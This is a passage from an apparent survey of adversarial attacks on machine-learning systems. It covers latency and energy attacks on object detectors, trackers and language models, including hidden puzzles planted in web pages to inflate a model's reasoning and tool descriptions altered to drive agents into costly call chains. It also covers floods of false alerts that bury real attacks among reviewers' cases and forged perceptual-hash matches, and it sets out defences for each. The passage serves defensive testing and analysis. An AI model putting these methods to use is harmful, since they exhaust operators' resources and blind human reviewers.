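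That conclusion is too broad for some systems. EVADE's limit of 100 milliseconds is three times as long as a frame at 30 frames a second. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Can't Slow Me Down* that a small computer for robots and vehicles processed only 13 frames a second under attack, and 43 after they trained the detector to resist. At 13 frames a second, each frame takes about 77 milliseconds, which is within EVADE's limit but far too slow for a 30-frame camera, so the two results are compatible. EVADE's hardware result is also a calculation from artificial boxes, not a timing of every attack on every platform. *Can't Slow Me Down* traces part of the delay to moving data between the GPU and the main processor, so a tester should time the whole path on the real device.

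EVADE also tested three defences, but the result for the most prominent one measures the number of boxes rather than delay. The YOLO software runs NMS first and then discards all but the best 300 boxes. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered this limit to 10, and the number of boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the ordinary 5. However, the new limit guaranteed that the number could not exceed 10, and it applied only after NMS had run. The result shows that the next stage received fewer boxes but, as the survey points out, not that NMS ran any faster.

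The re-evaluation covers one family of detectors and leaves out a projected-light attack whose code was not public. It is good evidence that the published NMS attacks depend heavily on the model and its settings, but it provides little evidence about the tracker that receives the boxes.

### Tracking objects across frames

A tracker keeps a pool of known objects, called tracks. In each frame it predicts where every track should be, compares the predictions with the new boxes, and starts a new track for any box that matches none. It keeps unmatched tracks for a while in case the object is only hidden. The number of comparisons is roughly the number of tracks times the number of boxes.

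False boxes can therefore slow the tracker long after the frame in which they appear. Suppose the detector passes on at most five boxes per frame and the tracker keeps a lost track for four frames. With two pedestrians in view, the tracker makes about 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons per frame. An attacker who fills all five places with false boxes in new positions each frame can build up 20 tracks, which leads to 20 × 5 = 100 comparisons per frame, although the detector never exceeds its limit. The survey reports that SlowTrack, which exploits this build-up, caused crashes in about 95% of runs in a driving simulator, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

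Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, ran a version of the SlowTrack attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots. The attack increased the average pool from 20.5 tracks to 1,677.7 and the tracker's time per frame from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. Tracking alone would then limit the system to about seven frames a second. With video at 30 frames a second, processing every frame in order would leave 23 waiting after the first second. Dropping old frames would avoid the backlog, but a car at 50 km/h would travel almost two metres between updates.

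The attack made the tracker 43 times slower but the whole pipeline only about 4.5 times slower, because the detector took most of the time. The pipeline was too slow for a 33-millisecond deadline even before the attack, so the researchers used a 50-millisecond deadline instead. The attack raised the share of missed deadlines from 0% to 100%.

This was close to a worst case, because the attack had full access to the models and no limit on how much it could change the picture. It also cut a standard tracking accuracy score from 57.19 to 1.08, so the operator would have had other signs of trouble. On one of seven videos, which showed a crowded street, the attack increased the pool by only a fifth and the total time by 6%.

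Some newer detectors do not use NMS. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three of them with one fixed pattern per detector. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal because they evaluate the same number of possible boxes for every picture, but the extra boxes still overloaded the trackers that received them. The table shows results for the detector YOLOv10-n with three trackers. Each cell gives the combined slowdown of detector and tracker, followed by the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline.

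| Tracker | Budget 8 (of 255) | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% | 2.59×, 0% | 6.90×, 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% | 4.37×, 17% | 13.54×, 100% |
| BoT-SORT, correcting for camera movement | 1.14×, 12% | 1.51×, 70% | 3.30×, 100% |

At the usual budget of 8, the attack made OC-SORT twice as slow, but OC-SORT missed no deadlines. BoT-SORT slowed by only 14% but missed 12% of its deadlines, because correcting for camera movement already used most of the available time. The attack probably didn't cause most of those misses, since BoT-SORT missed 7% even at a budget of 4, where it was only 1% slower than normal. The slowdown varied between patterns and sets of frames. For another detector with ByteTrack, four measurements at a budget of 8 showed slowdowns by factors of 1.05 to 1.22.

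These figures assume that the detector and tracker take turns, each waiting for the other to finish. Many systems run both at once on successive frames, so the slower stage determines how often results come out. Suppose the detector takes 20 milliseconds and an attack slows the tracker from 3 milliseconds to 15. A result still comes out every 20 milliseconds, but each one is 12 milliseconds older. If the attack slows the tracker to 60 milliseconds, the system produces a third as many results as before.

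### Zeros and early exits

A latency attack can also target the values computed inside a network. ReLU, a common component of image networks, replaces every negative value with zero. Some specialised hardware saves time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an attacker can reduce those savings with inputs that produce fewer zeros. Hardware that performs these multiplications anyway has no such savings for the attack to remove.

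Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that pictures with large areas of a single colour produce the fewest zero activations. The network's filters respond to patterns, and a flat area has none, so their outputs lie in a narrow range around zero. The next step shifts and rescales these outputs, and even a slight shift upwards can make almost all of them positive. A busy picture produces a wider range, so many values stay negative and ReLU sets them to zero. For ResNet-18, the share of non-zero values after ReLU was 59% for ordinary photographs and 71% for nearly uniform pictures. If computation were proportional to that share, the attack would raise it by 20%, and even a picture with no zeros at all would raise it by only 69%.

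An attacker can therefore undo only limited savings. Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced sponge examples, had already found a smaller effect on image models than on language models. A later study by te Lintelo and colleagues, which the survey cites, measured at most about 3% more energy on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results. A tester can check a particular device with little effort by comparing a few flat pictures with ordinary ones.

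Spiking networks are more exposed because they compute only when a unit sends a pulse. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) increased the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times with changes computed separately for each input, while the predicted class stayed the same at least 98% of the time. The extra work could drain a battery without any visible fault. One fixed pattern for all inputs increased the operations by only 1.09 to 1.24 times, but it is the more realistic threat because the attacker doesn't have to compute anything while the device is running. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy use from the number of operations and did not measure it on a chip.

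Early-exit networks can answer at several points. If the score of the top-ranked class is high enough at the first point, the network skips the remaining layers. An attacker can lower that score and force the input through every layer. An attack called DeepSloth targeted a network that ran partly on a small device and partly in the cloud. According to the survey, the attack sent 96% of small pictures to the cloud and raised their average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. When the attacker had full access, it also reduced accuracy by 75 to 99%.

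When many devices share a cloud service, other users also have to wait. GateDrain, another attack in the survey, increased the share of inputs that devices passed to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, without sending any extra inputs. A simple queueing model shows why this matters. If requests arrive at random at rate $\lambda$ and the server can handle $\mu$ per second on average, the average time from arrival to answer is

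$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

Suppose the devices process 100 inputs a second and the cloud can handle 110. If the devices send the cloud 46.3 requests a second, each takes 16 milliseconds on average. At 99.9 requests a second, the average is 99 milliseconds, so roughly doubling the load makes the delay about six times as long. In GateDrain's simulations, the 99th-percentile delay for honest requests grew by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8. A tester who measured only the attacker's own requests would miss this slowdown.

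### Long answers and long reasoning

These attacks can have a larger effect on language models. According to the survey, sponge examples increased the models' running time and energy use about 30-fold and slowed a commercial translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. That is a 6,000-fold slowdown, but one more millisecond of ordinary delay in the baseline would halve the factor, so the six-second response time is more informative for an operator.

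These models produce one token at a time, so a longer answer takes more computation. The operator normally sets a maximum length, and if all tokens cost about the same, the amplification factor cannot exceed

$$\frac{\text{maximum length}}{\text{ordinary length}}.$$

If a model's output is capped at 600 tokens and an ordinary output is 20 tokens long, an attack can stretch the output to at most 30 times its ordinary length. Raising the cap to 6,000 tokens raises that limit to 300 times, even if the attack is no better. NMTSloth, a study of translation models, found that 1,370 of 1,455 public models had a cap between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. Changing a single character or token in the input increased running time on a CPU by 85% to 3,153%.

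Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these can be much longer than the answer. The survey describes ReasoningBomb, whose prompts led models to generate an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary prompts. ReasoningBomb is also known for a ratio of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. This ratio shows how little the attacker has to type, but it is not an amplification factor, because an ordinary short question can also lead to a long answer.

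In the OverThink attack, the attacker hides unrelated puzzles in a public web page and needs no access to the model. A model that reads the page for an honest user works on the puzzles before answering. The answers stayed correct, but reasoning tokens increased up to 46-fold. Testers can check for this with the same planted documents they use to test for prompt injection, counting tokens as well as checking answers.

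Agents, which call other programs to complete a task, can also repeat steps that use a lot of computing power. In one attack from the survey, changes to a tool's written description caused agents to make long chains of calls that used more than 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much as usual. The agents still completed their tasks. Capping the length of each answer would not have limited the chain, because every answer in it could be short.

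Some prompts slow a model down without making the output longer. In mixture-of-experts models, a prompt that repeats the same token can send all the work to a few experts and leave the others idle. The survey reports that this made Mixtral-8x7B about three times slower. Such prompts need no optimisation, so they are worth trying early in a test.

### Limiting the work

A work budget is a fixed limit on the computation in a compute-intensive stage, or on the number of items admitted to it. It applies to every input, so the defender doesn't have to recognise the attack. The survey distinguishes admission caps, which limit what enters a stage, from emission caps, which limit what leaves it. Only an admission cap limits the work done within the stage. If 30,000 boxes enter NMS and the software returns the best 300, NMS may still have to make 450 million comparisons. Admitting only 1,000 boxes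 limits the number of comparisons to about 500,000.

Any such cap can discard real objects, as *Overload* acknowledges. *TrackFlood* measured the trade-off by placing an admission cap between the detector and the tracker. The table shows the share of detections in unaltered video that each cap let through, and the slowdown that remained under an attack with a budget of 8.

| Detector | Boxes admitted per frame | Ordinary detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
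|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | No limit | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR-l | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR-l | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26-n | No limit | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26-n | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26-n | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

For RT-DETR-l, the strictest cap removes a 7% delay but also discards more than half of the ordinary detections. It would do more harm than good here, because the attack at this strength caused no missed deadlines with this tracker. A cap might be justified against the stronger attacks, which the table doesn't cover. An attacker who knows about the cap could also give false boxes higher confidence than real ones, and the tracker would then stay fast but follow objects that don't exist.

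Limiting the number of boxes per frame does not stop the pool of tracks from growing, so *TrackShield* places its limits inside the tracker, where they allow at most 564 comparisons per frame in the main test. With these limits alone, 79.6% of frames still missed the 50-millisecond deadline. Adding a rule that deletes suspicious tracks reduced this to 0.7% and cut the tracker's time to 6.27 milliseconds. On ordinary video, the tracking score dropped slightly, from 57.57 to 56.51.

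Under attack, however, the rule deleted every new track while the alarm lasted, and the pool shrank to an average of 1.8 tracks, from 20.5 in ordinary operation. The system met its deadlines but was tracking almost nothing. On the crowded video where the attack had barely worked, the defence still cut the pool to about a tenth of its normal size. *TrackShield* describes its aim as keeping the tracker responsive, not restoring its accuracy, and a tester has to report both responsiveness and accuracy.

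Operators often set a limit from ordinary data. *TrackShield* uses the 99th percentile for each stage, so about 1% of ordinary frames exceed each limit. Those frames will tend to come from the busiest scenes, where losing an object may matter most. The researchers also set the limits using clean frames from the same video they later tested, so a car driving from a quiet road into a city centre could exceed them more often. For a service with a million requests a day, a limit at the 99th percentile would cut off 10,000 legitimate requests. The operator can send heavy requests to a slower queue instead of refusing them, or give higher limits to customers with a known need.

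For language models, a limit on the number of requests doesn't limit the amount of computation. If an account may send 60 requests a minute and each one uses 18,759 tokens, the account can use 1.1 million tokens a minute. With ordinary requests of about 2,900 tokens, it would use about 174,000. A token budget applies the same limit in both cases. It has to include hidden reasoning and all the calls an agent makes for one task, or the attacker will shift the extra computation to whatever the budget leaves out.

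Timeouts are easier to add, but they stop a request only after it has used its full time allowance. If the client software then retries three times, one attack input can use four allowances. If the timeout starts when a request arrives, honest users' requests may also expire in the queue while the server works on the attacker's. Counting only computation time avoids this, but it doesn't shorten the queue.

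Isolating users keeps one person's computationally heavy inputs from delaying everyone else. The operator can give each user a separate queue and a guaranteed share of the hardware. If ten users each have a tenth of a server, an attacker can exhaust only that tenth, but an honest user with a sudden large job can't use the rest even when it is idle. Letting users borrow idle capacity until its owner needs it avoids much of this waste. Attackers can still get more than one share by opening several accounts. Isolation also works poorly against OverThink, because the request comes from the honest user who asked about the web page, and the puzzles use up that user's share.

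Limits can also force a system under attack to either slow down or discard data. The survey describes AESOP, an attack on systems in which one model's output determines how much work later models receive. In a version with realistic queues and limits, the system either slowed from 0.578 inputs a second to 0.006 or discarded 96.7% of its data. The tester should keep the attack running until the queues fill to see which way the system fails, then measure how long it takes to recover after the attack ends.

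### What response time gives away

Variable running time can also act as a timing side channel, leaking information to an attacker who isn't trying to slow the system down. A fast answer from an early-exit network suggests that it was confident, and a slow answer from an object detector suggests that it found many boxes. According to the survey, Biton and colleagues used the running time of NMS to improve attacks that otherwise rely only on the model's decisions. One version of GateDrain needed even less information, observing only whether the device had passed a picture to the cloud, at most 31 times per picture.

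Over the internet, the attacker has to separate this signal from ordinary variation in delay. Suppose two versions of a picture differ by 0.5 milliseconds in processing time, and the network adds random variation with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. With $n$ timings of each version, the standard error of the difference is

$$5 \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \text{ milliseconds.}$$

The attacker needs 800 timings of each version to reduce the measurement error to 0.25 milliseconds, half the size of the signal. A detector that looks for repeated inputs would flag that many identical queries. An attacker on the same machine as the model would need far fewer because delays vary less there.

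The direct defence is to hold every answer until a fixed time has passed. This works only if the system has a work budget, because otherwise some inputs will take longer than the fixed time. It also makes every user wait as long as the slowest permitted input takes, so if ordinary answers take 20 milliseconds and the budget allows 60, all of them will take 60. Rounding each response time up to the next multiple of 20 milliseconds adds less delay and reveals only whether the input fell into the 20, 40 or 60 millisecond step. Neither method hides differences in energy use or in the load on shared hardware.

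## Floods of errors and the loss of trust

An attacker who can't slow a system down may still be able to make people stop using it by causing errors. For example, a driver might switch off a car's sign reader after it has made the car brake needlessly too many times.

### Scattered errors and false alarms

MITRE ATLAS lists two techniques of this kind. In one, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, an attacker uses adversarial inputs to degrade a model's performance, so that people lose confidence in it over time. The organisation then wastes money trying to repair the model and doing by hand the work it was meant to automate.

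This works best when nobody suspects an attack. Suppose the toll camera bills 40,000 vehicles a day and gets 200 bills wrong, and opponents of the toll use stickers and roadside objects to cause 60 more errors. The daily number of errors would typically vary by about 14 either way by chance, so the operator will probably notice the increase. But a dirty lens, a software update or a new model of van could also explain it, and the attackers can carry on while the operator cleans the lens and retrains the model. *Adversarial Attacks*, an essay on AI in national security, makes a similar argument about image analysis, though it offers no measurements. Analysts can probably correct a single weapon system misread as a community centre, but many such errors over time could damage trust in intelligence systems.

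MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes inputs that increase the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. Unlike scattered errors, chaff can work even after analysts realise what is happening, because they still have to find the real alerts among the false ones. Pauling and colleagues add that a stream of false positives can strain the system itself.

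The entry on chaff also covers AI agents. An attacker can trigger large numbers of minor events or actions that need a person's approval. MITRE mentions only the wasted time, but another risk is that someone who has just approved 200 harmless file transfers may approve the next request without reading it, even if it is a payment.

### What 5,000 false alerts do to a review team

Suppose a monitoring system checks a million events a day, 100 of which are real attacks. If it detects 99% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other events, it produces 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only 9% of the alerts are true, even though the system is accurate, because harmless events outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to one.

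A team that can review 1,500 alerts a day will see all 99 detected attacks. Now an attacker adds 5,000 chaff alerts. The total rises to about 6,100, and the share of true alerts falls to 1.6%. With $T$ true alerts, $F$ ordinary false alarms, $K$ chaff alerts and time for $C$ reviews, a team that picks alerts at random will on average see

$$T \times \min\left(1, \frac{C}{T + F + K}\right)$$

real attacks. In this case that is about 24 instead of 99, although the detector is working exactly as before.

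The first 400 chaff alerts hide no attacks, because they only fill the team's spare time. Hiding half of the real attacks takes about 1,900 chaff alerts, hiding three quarters takes 4,900, and hiding seven eighths takes 10,900. Chaff is also less effective at hiding an intrusion that sets off several alerts. With 4,900 chaff alerts, each true alert has a 25% chance of review, but the team has about a 76% chance of seeing at least one alert from an intrusion that sets off five.

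Few teams would pick alerts at random. If a team reviews the highest-scoring alerts first, low-scoring chaff does little harm, but chaff that outscores the real attacks can fill all 1,500 review slots, so the team sees none of the real attacks. If the team keeps unreviewed alerts, one day of chaff also leaves a backlog of 4,600, which takes more than 11 days to clear when the team has time for only 400 extra reviews a day.

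*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) models this kind of attack, in which feints use up operators' attention and hide the real attacks. It evaluates a tool that periodically highlights selected alerts so that the others don't distract the operator. The risk was lowest when operators deliberately ignored a certain share of alerts. *RADAMS* (2021), which continues this work, notes that people have built tools for feint attacks on detection systems and shown that they work against Snort, a widely used intrusion detector.

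### Making an attack detector raise false flags

A website could monitor posts with a classifier that decides what each post contains and an attack detector that checks for signs that someone altered the text to fool the classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a way to make the detector flag a post while the classifier still labels it correctly. A moderator who checks the post sees an alarm but no apparent problem, and may come to distrust the detector.

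The attack removes one word at a time to find the words that matter most to the classifier. It then uses a language model to suggest words to insert next to the most important one. If a suggestion triggers the detector without changing the classifier's output, the attack has succeeded. If none does, the attack inserts the word that brings the text closest to being flagged and continues with the next position.

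Rusert tested three detectors (WDR, FGWS and UAPAD) on news articles sorted by topic (AG News) and on three sets of film reviews sorted into positive and negative. The table shows the share of texts each detector flagged before and after the attack, averaged over three classifiers per dataset.

| Dataset | Average length | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 words | 13% → 39% | 17% → 65% | 13% → 58% |
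| IMDB | 215 words | 14% → 34% | 11% → 82% | 23% → 44% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 21 words | 34% → 88% | 16% → 86% | 25% → 74% |
| SST-2 | 20 words | 37% → 92% | 26% → 85% | 33% → 74% |

Across all datasets, detection accuracy fell by 39 percentage points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points, because the attack rejects words that would cause an error but keeps those that happen to correct one.

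However, the detectors already flagged at least 11% of untouched texts. On a site with a million posts a day, that would mean at least 110,000 reviews a day even without an attack, so few sites could use these detectors on every post. The attack also needs confidence scores from both models, which an outsider is unlikely to get from a detector whose results only moderators see. In the set-up that Rusert describes, the site may reject a post as soon as the classifier flags it, so an attacker who wanted to keep moderators busy would do better with altered harmless posts than with hate speech.

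Rusert also asked three people to judge whether texts were under attack after seeing both models' answers. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of untouched texts, 67% of texts altered by an ordinary attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. With only 40 texts of each kind, the last figure has a margin of error of about 15 points. The low agreement on RedHerring texts shows that people found many of the flags unconvincing, but not that they would stop using the detector. RedHerring does alter the texts, so a moderator might trust the flag more if it read "altered text" instead of "attack".

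Rusert's proposed defence bases the final decision on the classifier's confidence, which ordinary attacks tend to lower and RedHerring doesn't. With a threshold of about 0.9 on AG News, the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS correctly left unflagged rose from 35% to 83%. But FGWS also missed 11% of ordinary attacks, up from 3%. An attacker who can make the classifier err with very high confidence, as Carlini and Wagner's method allows, could avoid being flagged under this rule. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped much less. On Rotten Tomatoes, the retrained detector still wrongly flagged at least 84% of texts from a new attack.

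### Innocent pictures that trigger a match

Many online services use perceptual hashing to look for known illegal pictures. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The service compares the code of each upload with a database of codes, and a match can lead to human review, a closed account or a report to the police. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes how an attacker could spread harmless pictures with matching codes to set off many false alarms.

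Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested this on NeuralHash, which Apple had proposed to run on users' devices. NeuralHash uses a neural network to compute 96 numbers $y_i$ from a picture and keeps only their signs as the code. If $b_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for each bit of the code the attacker wants, the attack changes the picture to reduce

$$\frac{1}{96} \sum_{i=1}^{96} \max(0, -b_i y_i),$$

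which reaches zero when no sign is wrong. A second term discourages visible changes. The researchers extracted the network from a Mac and used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the illegal database. They forced a match for 90.81% of 10,000 other pictures, in an average of 1,190 steps. Many of the changes were hardly noticeable, but some left conspicuous patches of colour. For each picture they chose the database code that was already closest, which made the task easier. An attacker who only wants to cause alarms can do the same, since any match will serve.

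In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues attacked two widely used functions, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ. They worked with a leaked program that appears to be PhotoDNA. Since neither function provided a usable gradient, they estimated one from random changes, as HopSkipJump does, using the distance between the altered picture's code and the target's. In their main test on 30 pairs of pictures, they forced a match for 17 with PhotoDNA and for all 30 with PDQ. To force a match with an illegal picture, an attacker needs only its code.

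Prokos and colleagues say that services that scan pictures on their own servers weaken such attacks by having a person check each match. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also recommends human checks against false matches. These checks protect innocent users, but they take up reviewers' time, and chaff is meant to use up that time.

The computer time an attacker needs depends on the method. The PhotoDNA attack took about four hours per run, so 5,000 different forgeries would take 20,000 hours to produce, but only about 42 hours to review if each takes a reviewer 30 seconds. Attacks may become faster, however. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) analysed a function that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and found that it was differentiable. An attacker may therefore be able to compute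 exact gradients instead of estimating them from thousands of trials.

False matches can also occur without an attacker. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several pairs of different faces with the same NeuralHash code after computing only about 65,000 codes. Because 65,000 pictures form about two billion pairs, any particular two are still very unlikely to match. But at one match per two billion pairs, a service that compared ten million face pictures a day with a million stored face codes would get about 5,000 false matches a day.

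### How attacks change people's trust

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues ran an online experiment with 225 people to find out how attacks affect trust. Participants identified birds in photographs, choosing among nine species. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and then made a final choice. The model was 96% accurate on ordinary photographs, but the researchers used PGD to make it misclassify five of the first 16. The researchers chose these five at random for some participants, and for the others chose photographs on which people tend to be confident of their own answer. They left the last ten photographs unaltered, and the model classified all of them correctly.

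On those last ten, participants who had seen the model fail on easy photographs agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones. The effect was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.031$). The choice of photographs explained 2.1% of the variation between participants ($\eta^2 = 0.021$), which corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on reported trust was smaller ($\eta^2 = 0.015$) and not quite significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave up their own answer for the model's. It also made no clear difference whether the wrong answer was a random species or the one the model rated least similar.

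An attacker who wants to destroy trust should therefore probably cause errors that people can easily recognise, whereas one who wants a wrong answer accepted would avoid them. Lu and colleagues suggest giving easy tasks extra protection or using some as traps for attackers. They also designed an attacker that estimates a person's trust from whether they accept the model's advice, and attacks when that seems most worthwhile. It did better than simpler strategies, but they tested it only on simulated people.

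Lu and colleagues measured trust under a deliberate attack, but every participant saw attacks, so the experiment can't show how much trust the attacks destroyed in total. No study seems to have followed people who use a system in their jobs while an attacker makes it produce many errors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors, four of them with trust. They narrowed the list using keywords and automatic text comparison, so they may have missed some.

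According to the same review, attacks are self-limiting because people who no longer rely on a model can't be misled by it. This limits an attacker who wants people to act on wrong answers, but one who wants them to abandon the system succeeds when they stop relying on it.

It is unclear how long the damage lasts. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied attacks with the opposite aim, which use persuasive explanations to keep people trusting wrong answers. In their experiment with more than 200 people, trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation that came with it, and little carried over to the next task. Trust declined gradually when participants repeatedly noticed attacks, but it recovered after a run of honest answers. Overall trust in AI was about the same before and after the study, although a minority trusted it less afterwards. If people respond the same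 way to flagged emails or wrong toll bills, an attacker would have to keep causing visible errors to keep trust low.

False alarms and misses may also affect people differently, since false alarms give people a reason to ignore alerts and misses give them a reason to check even when there is no alert. The bird experiment can't show which does more damage, because misnaming a bird is neither a false alarm nor a miss. An operator can track both effects by recording how many alerts staff act on and how often they check without one.

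### Defences and how attackers can use them

The simplest defence against chaff is to group similar alerts. If the 5,000 chaff alerts come from ten templates, grouping turns them into ten cases, and the team can again review everything. Attackers can prevent this grouping by varying their chaff, but that takes more work. They can also make a real attack resemble the chaff. If a reviewer opens five alerts from a group of 501 and dismisses the rest, there is only a 1% chance that the one real alert was among the five. Reviewers can safely dismiss exact copies of a picture together, but not similar alerts about different computers.

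A limit per source caps how many alerts each sender, account or address can add to the queue. As with query limits, an attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. With a limit of 20 alerts a day, an attacker needs 250 accounts to add all 5,000 chaff alerts in one day. The limit can also hide a real attack. If the attacker uses up an account's 20 alerts on chaff and then launches the attack from the same account, the alert for the attack never reaches the team. The operator can avoid this by keeping the extra alerts and opening a case on any source that reaches its limit. However, an attacker who can forge a customer's address could use this rule to bring that customer under suspicion.

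The operator can also reserve review time for the systems that matter most. Suppose 40 of the 99 true alerts and 300 of the false alarms concern payment servers, and the operator reserves 340 reviews for them. If the chaff is aimed elsewhere, the team sees all 40 attacks on the payment servers and about 12 of the other 59, for a total of 52, compared with 24 under random review. But an attacker who learns of the rule can aim all the chaff at the payment servers. Even if the team reviews all the other alerts and uses every remaining review on the payment servers, it sees only about six of the 40 attacks there, compared with ten under random review. Dividing the reserve among several groups of systems and keeping the division secret may help.

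Flooded teams may also raise the alert threshold. If this removes the chaff and most false alarms but lowers detection from 99% to 70%, the team sees 70 real attacks a day instead of 24, so raising the threshold is reasonable during the flood. But if nobody lowers the threshold afterwards, 29 more attacks a day go undetected than before the flood, with no further effort from the attacker.

Random audits help catch what the other rules hide. The team opens a few randomly chosen alerts that were in dismissed groups, came from sources over their limit or fell below the threshold, and the attacker can't predict which. Using the results to retrain the detector or set the threshold is risky, because an attacker can fill the sample with chaff and make the detector seem too sensitive.

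Audits are also a poor way to find attacks that raise no alert. In the example, one such attack occurs each day among almost a million quiet events, so a team that checked 100 of these events a day would find one about every 27 years. Planting harmless test attacks is more informative. If the operator plants 20 a day that the detector is known to catch, the team should find all 20 in normal conditions but only about five during the flood. The reviewers must not be able to recognise the tests, or they may learn to look for those instead of real attacks.

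## Making the model itself harder to fool

Adversarial training can reduce the model's own weaknesses, which work budgets, query limits and alert rules do not fix. Certified robustness provides a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given input.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss after an attacker has made each image as hard as the budget allows:

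$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, alternated between the two on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

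1. Take a batch of training images and change each one at random within the budget.
2. Improve each change with ten steps of PGD, with a step size of 2/255, against the model as it currently is.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it.
4. Make new altered images for the next batch, because the old ones exploited parameters that have since changed.

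The TRADES loss function adds the ordinary loss on unaltered images to a penalty for how far an attack can move the model's output. A constant sets the balance between the two.

PGD finds a harmful change to the input but not necessarily the worst one, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. It also takes a lot of computation, because each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found that training a robust network took 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one.

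Replacing the ten steps with one saves most of this computation, but training can then collapse, a failure usually called *catastrophic overfitting*. The network's loss becomes curved in a way that makes the single step miss errors that a longer search still finds close by. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with plain FGSM at a budget of 12/255 had 80.23% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under AutoAttack, so checking only ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the failure.

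Single-step training can be made safer. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a small network. Its method collapses in half of all runs without a guard that checks for problems during training. All four guarded runs survived, which is encouraging, but there would be about a 6% chance of that even if the guard did nothing.

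### The best results so far

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Most of the figures come from AutoAttack, but RobustBench uses a lower figure where a stronger attack has produced one. The table groups the RobustBench entries by publication year and gives the best result up to the end of each year.

| Up to | Best robust accuracy | Same model, ordinary images |
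|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| April 2026 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The 2018 entry is the network of Mądry and colleagues, and Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked that record first in June 2026, and no adversarially trained model seems to have beaten it since. A figure of 75.28% is also cited for a version of the same network with an added component, but a more suitable attack reduced it to 73.10%.

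At 73.7% robust accuracy, an attacker can still fool the model on about 21% of the images it normally gets right. The problem is much harder with 100 classes instead of ten. RobustBench's best CIFAR-100 model has 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget and 75.22% accuracy on ordinary images.

For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10. The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained has the highest ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack, 71.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary images is 83.9%. The best earlier result they list is 59.6%. They tested on 5,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a top figure of 62.12% because the RobustBench list it analysed did not include Wang and colleagues' model.

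### The loss of ordinary accuracy

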